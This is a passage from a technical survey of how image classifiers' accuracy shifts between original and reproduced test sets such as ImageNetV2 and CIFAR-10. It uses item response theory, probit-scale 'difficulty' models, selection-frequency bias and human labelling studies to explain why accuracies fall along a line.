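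To fit an IRT model, we have to estimate the skills and the question parameters together. One common method starts with rough skill estimates, such as the number of correct answers, and uses them to estimate the question parameters. It then uses those parameters to improve the skill estimates, and repeats the two steps.

Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), fitted the 3PL model to 128 classifiers from 15 families and seven artificial ones, including three random guessers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. They used one invented dataset of 200 points and eight small real datasets.

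Estimated skill rose with accuracy, but many classifiers got a higher estimate than the one that is always right. This happened because weak classifiers were right more often than strong ones on the 20 points in the synthetic dataset with deliberately wrong labels. When the team removed those points, the perfect classifier had the highest estimated skill.

The invented dataset has three classes, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The fitted guessing parameters, which set the floors of the curves, were 0.0002, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.71 for four example points, so they did not measure guessing. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues conclude that the parameter only gives the curve more freedom to fit the data. We would therefore learn little about the floor that bends the probit line by estimating floors this way for single images.

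They also measured response curves directly. On a heart-disease dataset of 270 patients, they removed the cases that weak classifiers got right more often than strong ones, sorted the rest into six groups by estimated difficulty, and plotted the accuracy of nine classifiers on each group. Nearly all did well on the two easiest groups. A nearest-neighbour classifier was the best of the nine at low and medium difficulty but second worst on the hardest group. Its response curve therefore crosses most of the others, which cannot happen if every classifier has the same discrimination. But each group holds at most 46 patients, so one patient changes a classifier's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, and some of the crossings could be due to chance.

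Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, replaced right and wrong answers with the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct class. They put skill and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and described the new curves as more flexible than logistic ones. However, their formula for the average response is

1/(1 + e^(−a(logit(s) − logit(τ)))),

which is the 2PL curve after a logit transform of skill and difficulty. As with any rescaling of the skill axis, it changes no predicted accuracy. On 33 sets of student answers their model predicted better than a 2PL model fitted to the same data, but since both can produce the same predictions, the gain probably comes from the fitting. For example, they started their own model from each student's counts of right and wrong answers and the 2PL model from random values.

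They tested 12 classifiers on 400 to 1,000 images or points per dataset, with 20% of the test labels flipped. On handwritten 3s and 5s, skill and accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.33 across nine classifiers. AdaBoost, an ensemble of simple classifiers, had the lowest skill despite having one of the highest accuracies, 77.5%. It was often right but not very confident, giving the correct class an average probability of 0.56. Skill in this model measures confidence in the right answer as well as the chance of giving it, so we shouldn't compare it with skill in the difficulty model.

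The work closest to the results discussed so far uses ImageNet. *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) fits the 1PL, 2PL and 3PL models to the responses of 91 vision models on the validation set. The 91 include networks saved partway through training, because strong models alone give poor estimates.

| Model | Rank correlation of skill with accuracy | Rank correlation of image difficulty with share of models correct |
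|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 0.99 | −0.96 |
| 2PL | 0.98 | −0.91 |
| 3PL | 0.98 | −0.90 |

Skill therefore ranks the models almost exactly as accuracy does. The simplest item response model also reproduces accuracy well. Its predicted number of correct answers per model was off by about 159 out of 50,000 images, or 0.3 percentage points.

This follows from the logistic formulas. In the 2PL model, the only term in the log-probability of a classifier's answers that involves both its skill s and its answers is s·Σaⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ is 1 if it gets image j right and 0 otherwise. The best estimate of its skill therefore depends on its answers only through the weighted score Σaⱼxⱼ. In the 1PL model all the weights are 1, so the score is the number of correct answers, and ranking classifiers by estimated skill must give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The correlation is presumably 0.99 instead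 of 1 because the fitting method is approximate.

In an example from Cardoso and colleagues, three people each answer three of five questions correctly, and the one with the highest true score gets the hardest question wrong. The paper attributes this to consistency, since a person who answers a hard question correctly should also get the easier ones right. The weights, which do not depend on difficulty, give a more direct explanation. If we ignore guessing, the three weighted scores are 4.21, 3.98 and 3.77, in the same order as the true scores, because the top scorer correctly answered the questions with the highest discrimination.

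The extra parameters are more useful for choosing images than for ranking models. Ramachandran and colleagues ranked models on the ten ImageNet images with the highest discrimination, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from the full set. They chose the images using the same 91 models that they then ranked, so the correlation may be lower for new models. They also report preliminary evidence that an IRT model with several kinds of skill fits better than one with a single skill. Other researchers had already used IRT to build leaderboards for language-processing systems.

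### Several benchmarks on one scale

A whole dataset can also play the part of a question, as both Martínez-Plumed and colleagues and Chen and colleagues point out. The difficulty model shows when this works. The accuracy formula for benchmark k is

probit(accuracy) = a_k(s − b_k), with a_k = 1/√(σ_k² + 1) and b_k = μ_k,

so the benchmark behaves like a single question in the two-parameter normal ogive. A benchmark with widely varying images has low discrimination, because a gain in skill moves its accuracy only slowly. For two benchmarks, the slope and offset of the probit line are

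u = a₂/a₁ and v = a₂(b₁ − b₂).

In the invented example, the original set has a discrimination of 0.67 and a difficulty of 0, and the new set has a discrimination of 0.8 and a difficulty of 0.75. These values give the same slope of 1.2 and offset of −0.6 as before.

An index that gives each model one skill across many benchmarks therefore assumes a straight probit line between every pair of them. The lines must also be consistent with one another. If the slope from benchmark 1 to 2 is 1.2 and the slope from 2 to 3 is 0.9, the slope from 1 to 3 has to be 1.08. Ten benchmarks have 45 pairs, and so 90 slopes and intercepts, but a single scale has only 18 free numbers to fit them, so the assumption can fail in many ways. It fails for the tissue images in Camelyon17, where one skill per model cannot describe the scores on both the training hospitals and the new one.

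Cardoso and colleagues combined the 72 classification datasets of OpenML-CC18 without this assumption. Skills from separate IRT fits have different zeros and units, so averaging them is meaningless. They therefore treated each dataset as a tournament in which the classifier with the higher skill wins each pairing, and fed the results into Glicko-2, a rating system for competitive games. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, which discards part of the information in the skills. Random forests received the highest rating. Only 15% of the datasets were truly challenging, and half of the datasets were enough to evaluate the classifiers about as well as the full collection.

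## What makes the new images harder, and whether the rise is uniform

In the difficulty model, every classifier loses accuracy because the new images are harder. So far, the only evidence that they are harder is the lost accuracy, so the explanation is circular. To avoid this, we need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the classifiers' scores. Recht and colleagues had one in selection frequency, which comes from crowd workers. Later researchers added human accuracy and the time people need to recognise an image.

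### Selection frequency as a dial

Recht and colleagues built three versions of ImageNetV2 from the same candidate images and reviewed the labels in each. The versions differ only in the rule for choosing ten images per class. The main version matches the selection frequencies of the original images, the second uses images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and the third uses the ten images with the highest frequencies. The last column of the table gives each average change as a probit gap for a model with 75% accuracy on the original images.

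| Version | Mean selection frequency | Average top-1 change | Average top-5 change | Probit gap at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched frequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.34 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.10 |
| Top images | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | −0.07 |

A straight line fits the models' accuracies well on all three versions. Changing the selection frequency therefore raises or lowers all the accuracies together and keeps the points near a line, as a change in mean difficulty does in the model. The 14-point gap between the first version and the third is about as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, leaving out AlexNet and the SqueezeNets. By their analysis, Recht and colleagues could have built a test set with even lower accuracies from correctly labelled images that, on average, more than half of the workers had selected.

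Crowd workers made their choices without any classifier, so this evidence is not circular. But the original images had a mean selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, slightly below the matched version's 0.73, and every model is still much less accurate on the matched version. By interpolation between the other two versions, a new test set would need a mean frequency of about 0.90 to give the original accuracies. Either selection frequency misses most of what makes the new images hard, or the matching was flawed.

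### How noisy votes made the matched images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, but Recht and colleagues had to estimate it from about ten workers per image. Some images got more votes than their true frequency would predict, and others got fewer. These errors average out over all images, but not over the images that a researcher picks because of their votes.

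Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, another holds fair coins, and every coin is flipped ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time, so they "match" the rigged ones. Only new flips would reveal the mistake, because both kinds of coin have the same record of ten heads out of ten.

The Flickr candidates were probably worse on average than the ImageNet images, which had already passed one round of selection. So a candidate with seven votes out of ten is more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a poor image that got extra votes by chance.

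A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which favours higher values, among the ImageNet images. A correct match would accept a candidate of true frequency s at a rate proportional to s. With n votes per image, the matching procedure accepts a candidate with k votes at a rate proportional to k + α. Averaged over the votes that the candidate might get, this is proportional to ns + α. The extra α lets in too many poor images, and the new set becomes a mixture:

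n/(n + α + β) × the ImageNet distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × the candidate distribution.

With α = β = 2 and ten votes, 29% of the new set has the quality of unfiltered candidates. Its mean true frequency is 0.57 instead of the intended 0.60, and its standard deviation is 0.21 instead of 0.20. The mechanism makes the images harder on average and slightly more varied, which would push the probit slope just below 1, as in the fit to all 67 ImageNet models. The values of α and β are only illustrative, and selection frequency is not on the same scale as τ, so the calculation indicates only the direction of the effect.

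To test the idea, Engstrom and colleagues showed every image of the matched version and a subset of the original images to 40 new workers each. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, reversing the small advantage the new images had before. Both values are higher than in 2019, probably because the team paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. Workers saw old and new images mixed in the same grids and could not tell them apart, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

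The votes from 2019 support the same conclusion. When the team repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the average accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. When they chose images with one set of votes and checked them with another, the first set overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what the accuracies would have been if the new images had the same true frequencies as the old ones. Giving more weight to new images with high frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because even 40 votes give noisy frequencies. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for about 8 of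 the 11.7 points. For a model at 75% accuracy, the probit gap shrinks from 0.34 to 0.11.

This result supports the explanation that ImageNetV2's images are harder, and it identifies where most of the extra difficulty came from. The drop in accuracy is real, and the reanalysis explains why it was large even though the two sets had seemed equally clear to people.

The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. It lowered the raw slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the slope is no longer clearly above 1. The lower slope is not by itself a sign of overfitting, because a uniform rise of 0.11 would give raw slopes of about 1.05 to 1.09 at the accuracies of most of the networks, which is within the margin. But a flatter expected line makes overfitting harder to detect, and Engstrom and colleagues list overfitting among the possible causes of the remaining 3.6 points.

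Two other biases could explain part of the remainder. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what the grid shows, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Also, two groups of workers approved the original images, those who built ImageNet and those of 2019, while only the second group approved the new ones.

### How people score on the old and new images

Crowd workers judged whether an image shows a given class, but classifiers have to name the class, so a fairer comparison gives people the classifiers' task. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with nine graduate students. They used the roughly 5% of each test set that the fewest models had classified correctly, which gave 500 old images and 115 new ones. The students labelled them in random order without knowing which set an image came from. Four did better on the old images and five on the new. Their average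 accuracy was 77.2% on the old images and 78.0% on the new.

With only 115 new images, each student's score has a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Recht and colleagues call it a preliminary study.

Shankar et al. ran a much larger experiment on ImageNet. Many of its images show several objects, so a person may give a correct answer and still miss the official label. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on 40,683 images, about 183,000 predictions, and marked each as right or wrong. They found more than one valid label for 18.2% of the original images. The resulting measure, multi-label accuracy, counts any valid label as correct.

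Five of the researchers then trained on other images from the original validation set and labelled 1,000 images from each test set. The probit gaps in the table follow from their published accuracies. AdvProp and FixRes were among the strongest models of 2020, and FixRes's training data included a billion Instagram images.

| Model or person | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
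| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 0.31 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 0.33 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 0.44 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.05 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.07 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.06 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.09 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.11 |

The probit scale matters here because people score close to 100%, where even a real rise in difficulty lowers accuracy by only a few points. If their accuracy had fallen by the models' gap of about 0.35 on the probit scale, labeller A would have scored 85.3% on the new images and labeller E 94.3%. They actually scored 91.1% and 96.5%. Each person's drop has a sampling error of about one point, so the data are consistent with a small rise in difficulty for people, but not with one as large as the models show.

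Labellers A, B and C had reviewed the images earlier, which might have helped them, although they took a six-month break before the test. Labellers D and E had never seen the images, and their gaps are nearly the same.

### Ambiguous and wrong labels

The multi-label scores also show that part of the drop has little to do with recognising objects. The best models lose about 11 points in top-1 accuracy between the two sets, but the three models above lose only 5 to 8 points when any valid label counts. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabels ImageNetV2 to allow several labels per image, and likewise finds that top-1 accuracy falls as the number of possible labels grows. In the difficulty model, an image with three valid labels, only one of them official, has a high τ because a classifier must guess which one the test-set builders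 chose.

Wrong labels also make images look harder. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines hard test sets built by keeping the images that models fail on. In one such set, screened from ImageNetV2, 36 models not used in the screening scored 23%, compared with 72% on all of ImageNetV2. They scored 45% on the screened images whose labels a separate human check had confirmed. Wrong labels therefore account for 22 of the 49 points by which the screened images looked harder. These are the most extreme images, so the share is much smaller in ImageNetV2 as a whole. But anyone who estimates τ from classifiers' errors will find many labelling mistakes among the images with the highest τ.

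### Harder for classifiers but not for people

Under the difficulty model, classifiers with the same accuracy on the original images should also have the same accuracy on the new ones. The five human labellers, treated as classifiers, do not fit this model, because their points lie well above the line for the networks. In item response theory, this is called differential item functioning between networks and people.

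τ therefore describes how hard an image is for a certain population of classifiers, in this case networks that mostly learned from the same 1.2 million ImageNet training images, and is not a property of the image alone. The new images could differ from the training images in ways that people do not notice or care about. Shankar et al. argue that people prove that a classifier with equal accuracy on both sets can exist.

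The lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured mean that people also find the new images less clear. This can be compatible with the earlier result if the extra images are a little ambiguous or unusual. A crowd worker who glances at 48 small pictures may leave out an odd view of a throne, while a trained labeller with plenty of time still names it correctly. Selection frequency would then reflect a difference that lowers networks' accuracy by 8 points and careful people's accuracy by almost nothing.

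Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured difficulty for people more finely, by how briefly they can see an image and still recognise it. They showed online workers 4,771 images from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds each. A pattern then appeared to stop further visual processing, and the workers chose among 50 classes. Forty-two workers saw each image, seven at each of six durations. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half the workers who saw it for that long were right.

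The two datasets had nearly the same distribution of difficulty by this measure, but models do much worse on ObjectNet. This makes it hard to interpret τ as difficulty for people. If viewing time measured τ, two test sets with the same distribution would give u = 1 and v = 0, and every model would score the same on both.

Human and model difficulty overlap. When people need to view an image for longer, networks learn it later in training, settle on an answer for it in later layers, and can be fooled by smaller changes to its pixels. But using these three measures, Mayo and colleagues could sort images into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy.

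They also report that the models' gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet is wider on images that people find hard. A uniform rise in difficulty would produce some of this widening, because the same probit gap corresponds to more percentage points at 60% accuracy than at 95%. ObjectNet is also a much larger shift than ImageNetV2, and the team cropped each image around its object, which removed the clutter that may make other images hard.

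### Does difficulty follow a normal distribution?

The derivation of the straight line assumed that difficulty is normally distributed. The viewing-time distributions seem to contradict this, since they lean so heavily towards easy images that Mayo and colleagues attribute nearly 90% of benchmark performance to those images. The skew is weak evidence against the model, because the number of viewers who fail is a bounded scale, and rescaling can turn a skewed distribution into a normal one.

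The other measurement looks more serious. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, compared many networks' answers on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They first trained 13 networks with different settings, such as architecture, optimiser and random starting weights. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%. They then tested 11 published models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and OpenAI's CLIP. Allowing for one exception among the models, 46.0% of the images were "trivial", 11.5% were "impossible" and only 42.5% lay in between. They call this split dichotomous data difficulty.

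The two heaps at the ends are consistent with a normally distributed τ, because they describe the chance that a network is right, Φ(s − τ), and not τ itself. If τ is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean equal to the network's skill s, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a larger standard deviation they pile up at both ends, because most images are then far too easy or far too hard for the noise to matter.

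We can check whether a normal distribution gives heaps of the right size. The 13 networks' mean accuracy of 69.05% fixes their skill relative to the images, leaving the spread σ as the only free parameter. The table shows the difficulty model's predictions for 13 networks of equal skill with independent noise. Error consistency measures how often two networks are right or wrong on the same images, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

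| Spread σ | All 13 right | All 13 wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.8% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 39.5% | 9.0% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 14.4% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 53.8% | 17.9% | 0.77 |
| Measured | 48.2% | 14.3% | about 0.7 |

A spread of 3 matches all three measurements, although we adjusted only that number. Meding and colleagues compared their data with networks that make independent errors on equally difficult images (the first row of the table), and with a version in which harder images become exponentially rarer. Neither fits the data, but a normal distribution with a wide spread does, so trivial and impossible images are not evidence against the difficulty model.

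The match does not prove that difficulty is normally distributed, since other distributions may fit three numbers equally well. According to earlier work that Meding and colleagues cite, about 6% of the validation images have label errors. Some of these must be among the impossible images, which the model does not allow for.

The same study gives some support to the other assumption behind the table, that noise is independent. After the team removed the images that were trivial or impossible for all the networks, the error consistency between many pairs fell close to zero. Most of their agreement had come from those images.

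In 81.4% of trials, observers shown one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that is easier for networks. In a second experiment, eight observers described 300 images. Networks were right on 61% of the images that the observers found normally presented and on 34% of those they found very odd. Networks also did worse on images with several kinds of object or no main object. No single feature explained the difference.

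The probit line is compatible with any spread of difficulty σ, so it doesn't determine how much difficulty rose relative to the noise. If σ is 3 on both test sets, a uniform rise with a probit gap of 0.35 means that mean difficulty rose by 0.35 × √10, or about 1.11, slightly more than the standard deviation of the noise. The estimate of σ also allows a test of the uniform rise without fitting a line. If difficulty rose by this amount, the same 13 networks should all be right on about 35% of the ImageNetV2 images, down from 48%, and all wrong on about 24%, up from 14%.

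## Where a single difficulty scale fails, and a weaker assumption that also gives the line

A single difficulty scale implies more than a straight line. If all classifiers share one order of difficulty, their errors must overlap by a specific amount, and no image can become harder to classify as classifiers improve. In records of which images each classifier got right, errors overlap about as much as the model implies, but some images are harder for better classifiers. Another theory predicts a nearly straight line without any difficulty scale.

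### How often two classifiers should make the same errors

In the threshold form of the model, a classifier is correct on an image when τ + ε is below its skill. Two classifiers face the same difficulty τ, but each has its own noise ε. Their sums therefore have covariance σ², and each has variance σ² + 1, so the correlation between them is

ρ = σ²/(σ² + 1).

If all images are equally difficult, ρ is 0 and the classifiers make independent errors. As the spread of difficulty grows, ρ approaches 1. The formula does not depend on either classifier's skill, so the correlation should be the same for every pair.

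Citing earlier measurements, Mania and Sra report that pairs of ImageNet classifiers agree about 0.25 more often than independent errors would produce. Two classifiers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. For two classifiers with 75% accuracy, the spread of difficulty follows in a few steps:

1. With independent errors they would agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of images, so the measured agreement is about 87.5%.
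2. They disagree on the other 12.5%. Because they are equally accurate, each is right alone on 6.25%. Both are right on 68.75% and both are wrong on 18.75%.
3. An accuracy of 75% puts each skill 0.674 standard deviations above the mean of τ + ε. The probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below that point is 56.25% if ρ is 0 and 75% if ρ is 1. It is 68.75% if ρ is about 0.88.
4. Solving the formula for σ² gives ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 7.3, so σ is about 2.7.

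This is close to the spread of 3 that matched the 13 networks of Meding and colleagues, although the two estimates use different networks and different statistics. The estimate is sensitive to the agreement figure, which is only approximate:

| Agreement above independence | Correlation ρ | Spread σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 2.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.96 | 4.7 |

With ρ fixed at 0.88, the model also predicts how often a weaker classifier is right where a stronger one is wrong. Mania and Sra call this the dominance probability.

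| Accuracies of the pair | Dominance probability, independent errors | Dominance probability, ρ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| 75% and 78% | 16.5% | 4.6% |
| 70% and 80% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| 60% and 80% | 12.0% | 1.0% |

The measured values for 66 ImageNet classifiers fit this pattern. All are below 9%, and the model's largest prediction is just under 8%, for two classifiers near 50% accuracy. The model predicts a value below 5% when two classifiers differ in accuracy by at least two or three points near 75%, or about six points near 50%. The measured value is below 5% for 76% of pairs. As predicted, the probability falls as the difference in accuracy grows.

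The model passes this test with one fitted number, but we cannot tell from average agreement whether the correlation is the same for every pair of classifiers. If the order of example difficulty differed between groups of classifiers, pairs within a group would share more errors than pairs from different groups.

### A line from similar errors and a limited shift

Mania and Sra explain the trend without assigning difficulties to images or skill levels to classifiers. They start from the observation that dominance probabilities are small. In the ideal case, which they call an ordered set, a better classifier correctly labels every image that a weaker one does.

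Three ordered classifiers with original accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% would divide the images into four groups. The table shows the size of each group in the original set and in a new set with a probit gap of 0.35, calculated from the difficulty model without noise.

| Group of images | Original share | New share | New divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 60% | 46.2% | 0.77 |
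| Only the two better ones right | 10% | 10.8% | 1.08 |
| Only the best one right | 10% | 11.9% | 1.19 |
| None right | 20% | 31.1% | 1.56 |

The new accuracies are 46.2%, 56.9% and 68.9%. On raw axes, the middle classifier lies 0.6 points below the line through the other two. It would lie on the line if the two middle groups had grown by the same factor, so the trend bends only because their factors, 1.08 and 1.19, differ. Changes of any size in the other two groups don't bend it, because they move all three points up or down together.

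Mania and Sra therefore need to limit only the groups on which the classifiers disagree. They assume that the new share of each such group is at least 1 − δ₁ times and at most 1 + δ₂ times its original share, with a small additional margin ν. For an ordered set, the distance of the middle classifier from the line is then at most

(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × the harmonic mean of the two accuracy differences,

plus some multiples of ν. The harmonic mean is small if either difference is small, so a classifier cannot be far from the line when it is close in accuracy to one of the other two.

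They measured these constants on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The 66 classifiers form 45,760 triples, each with six groups on which the three disagree, for a total of 274,560 groups. Every group fits within δ₁ = 0.31 and δ₂ = 0.38, with margins below 1 point. For 95% of the groups, δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 0.25 suffice, so most grew by 0 to 25%. The difficulty model gives similar growth rates, since a probit gap of 0.35 implies growth of 12% at an original accuracy of 69% and 31% at 83%.

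Both assumptions are necessary, as two of their invented examples show:

- Three ordered classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. In the new test set, the images that only the two better ones get right grow from 10% to 40%, and those that only the best gets right disappear. The new accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle classifier 20 points off the line.
- Three classifiers with the same accuracies make independent errors, and the shift stays within the limits measured on ImageNet. The new accuracies can still be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which is 16 points off the line. For ordered classifiers, the bound would be 5.5 points.

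Real classifiers are not perfectly ordered, so Mania and Sra also searched numerically for the worst case with dominance probabilities of up to 5%. The bound for the same accuracies rises from 5.5 to 8.4 points. If we draw the line to balance the three classifiers' errors, each misses it by at most half that bound.

These guarantees are loose. For ordered classifiers covering the range from 21% to 83%, their general formula allows a distance of about 11 points from the best line, but the largest measured distance on raw axes is 4.4 points.

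The theory also does not explain why accuracy fell. It allows the share of images that all classifiers get wrong to grow or shrink, so it is equally compatible with a new test set on which they all do better. The difficulty model explains both the drop and the line, but it needs stronger assumptions.

### Why the probit fit could be a coincidence

Mania and Sra also discuss why the probit straightens the trend on ImageNet. In their theory, the middle classifier falls furthest below the raw line when the share of images that separate it from the weaker classifier grows by the smallest factor allowed, and the share that separate it from the stronger one grows by the largest. The curve they drew of the lowest new accuracies permitted by the narrower limits of 0 and 25% closely followed the fitted probit line. They conclude that the good probit fit may be "a fortuitous consequence of the models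 saturating our bounds".

This would account for the size of the bend but not its direction. Their limits would also allow the growth factors to fall with accuracy, which would bend the trend the other way. In the difficulty model, the factor must rise with accuracy when difficulty rises uniformly, because it equals the local raw slope e^(δ(z₁ − δ/2)). The difficulty model therefore predicts the bend on ImageNet, while the weaker theory only allows it. But the difficulty model also assumes that difficulty plus noise is normally distributed, and no one has measured that distribution directly.

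CIFAR-10 shows the same difference. Mania and Sra need δ₂ = 1.7 to cover every group of CIFAR-10 images, so their theory gives only a weak guarantee there. Only groups that make up at most 3% of the original images need this large factor. The difficulty model predicts large factors for such groups, since many of them separate classifiers near 100% accuracy. With a probit gap of 0.48, the images that separate classifiers near 98% should become about 2.4 times as common.

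### A line from the shape of the data

*Accuracy on the Line* models two classes, each as a cloud of points, and derives a line for classifiers trained without knowledge of the direction of the shift. The error in the predicted line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The result requires the shift to multiply the whole covariance matrix by one constant, so that the spread of the data around each centre keeps its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this condition by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. Noise that was equally strong in every direction gave an R² of only 0.44 on probit axes, but noise with the same covariance as the images gave 0.93. The difficulty model does not predict this contrast because it does not describe the images. The two-class model also suggests why some classifiers leave the line, since extra training data could contain information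 about the direction of the shift.

### Images that better classifiers get wrong

In the difficulty model, noise can make a better classifier miss an image that a weaker one gets right, but the chance of being right, Φ(s − τ), rises with skill on every image. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, proved that the model has this property, and also that if image A is harder than image B for one classifier, it is harder for every classifier. They then looked for images that break the rule.

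They trained the same kind of network many times and recorded its accuracy on each image at many points during training. An image's accuracy profile is the share of networks that classify it correctly, plotted against the networks' accuracy on the whole test set. We can derive the profile that the difficulty model predicts. A network with overall accuracy p has skill μ + √(σ² + 1) × probit(p), so its chance of being right on an image of difficulty τ is

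Φ(μ − τ + √(σ² + 1) × probit(p)).

On probit axes, every image's profile should be a straight line with slope √(σ² + 1), or about 2.9 when the spread σ is 2.7. The chance of classifying an image of average difficulty correctly should rise from 23% at an overall accuracy of 40% to 77% at 60% and 93% at 70%.

Kaplun and colleagues sorted real profiles into four types. These include easy images, which have high accuracy even for weak networks, and hard images, which have low accuracy even for strong ones. On a third type, "compatible" images, accuracy stays close to the overall accuracy, so the profile rises much more gently than the model predicts. In item response theory, these images have low discrimination. The number of compatible images is uncertain because the sorting compares each profile with only three templates, and a steep profile that crosses 50% in the middle is also closest to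 the compatible template.

The fourth type, non-monotone images, directly contradicts the difficulty model because accuracy on them falls over some range as the networks improve. For example, one photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a soccer ball. Only the better networks detect the ball, which makes them less likely to predict the official label. Kaplun and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong or ambiguous labels for some of these images, but not all.

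They count an image as non-monotone if the drops in its profile add up to more than 0.1. With a limited number of training runs (ten per design on ImageNet and 50 on CIFAR-10), random variation also produces small drops, which could inflate the count.

A stronger test is whether images selected with one network design also get harder for another. Kaplun and colleagues built a test set for this from the test images of CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. To exclude wrong and ambiguous labels, they kept only images classified correctly by a fine-tuned version of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and took the 100 images per class with the largest drops.

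The resulting 1,000 images are called CIFAR-10-Neg. For both ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg falls by about 20 points as accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%. Random variation cannot fully explain this, because DenseNet-121 was not used to choose the images. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet, by contrast, improve on CIFAR-10-Neg as they improve on CIFAR-10. CLIP's perfect score on CIFAR-10-Neg after full fine-tuning is uninformative, because CLIP was used to filter the images.

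No version of the difficulty model can produce a falling trend, whatever the distribution of difficulty. But CIFAR-10-Neg is an extreme selection, and it does not show how common such images are in ordinary test sets. A reproduced test set can contain them and still give a line, since if they are about equally common in both sets, they lower accuracy on both. Suppose instead that 5% of the new images were of this kind and none of the original ones were. If accuracy on them fell from 50% to 30% as original accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, a probit slope of 1 would drop to about 0.90. The measured slopes on ImageNetV2 are 0.95 to 0.99, so it can have at most a small excess of such images unless something else raised the slope.

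### Which classifiers share an order of difficulty

Pre-training changes profiles more than network design does. Kaplun and colleagues compared ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks, training each either from scratch on CIFAR-10 or after pre-training on small ImageNet images. At the same overall accuracy, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch had profiles much closer to those of a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than to those of a pre-trained ResNet-18. Pre-training also eliminated nearly all non-monotone profiles.

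These results suggest that an image's difficulty depends largely on the classifiers' training data. Kaplun and colleagues give a theoretical example, Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process, in which predictions for an image depend on its similarity to the training images. A given training set fixes the order of difficulty, with images unlike the training data being harder, and a different training set can change that order.

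They also point out that Bayesian inference with correct prior assumptions never loses expected accuracy on any image as it receives more data. The falling profiles may therefore be a fault of current training methods. If so, they would become rarer as the methods improve. The effect of pre-training is consistent with this.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures how often a language model changes its answer when a problem is perturbed, and compares this with how difficult the problem is for other models. The two are positively correlated in all nine combinations of model and task, and the tasks include general-knowledge questions, logical proofs and reading comprehension. The correlation also appears among problems that the tested model answers correctly. One model's instability therefore helps predict which problems are hard for other models, as a shared difficulty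 scale would imply. But the stability of the difficulty ranking depends on which models are in the comparison group, so the scale is not a property of the problems alone.

### Classifiers above the line and a second skill

Classifiers above the line, which have high effective robustness, are rare. The best-known is zero-shot CLIP, which classifies images using the names of the classes, without training on ImageNet's labels. Mania and Sra guessed in 2021 that CLIP's errors are unlike those of earlier networks.

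Andreassen and colleagues confirmed this. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP and a large pre-trained network stopped partway through fine-tuning have higher dominance probabilities than any pair of standard classifiers. These networks violate the assumption of a shared order of difficulty, but they still satisfy Mania and Sra's other assumption, which limits the size of the shift.

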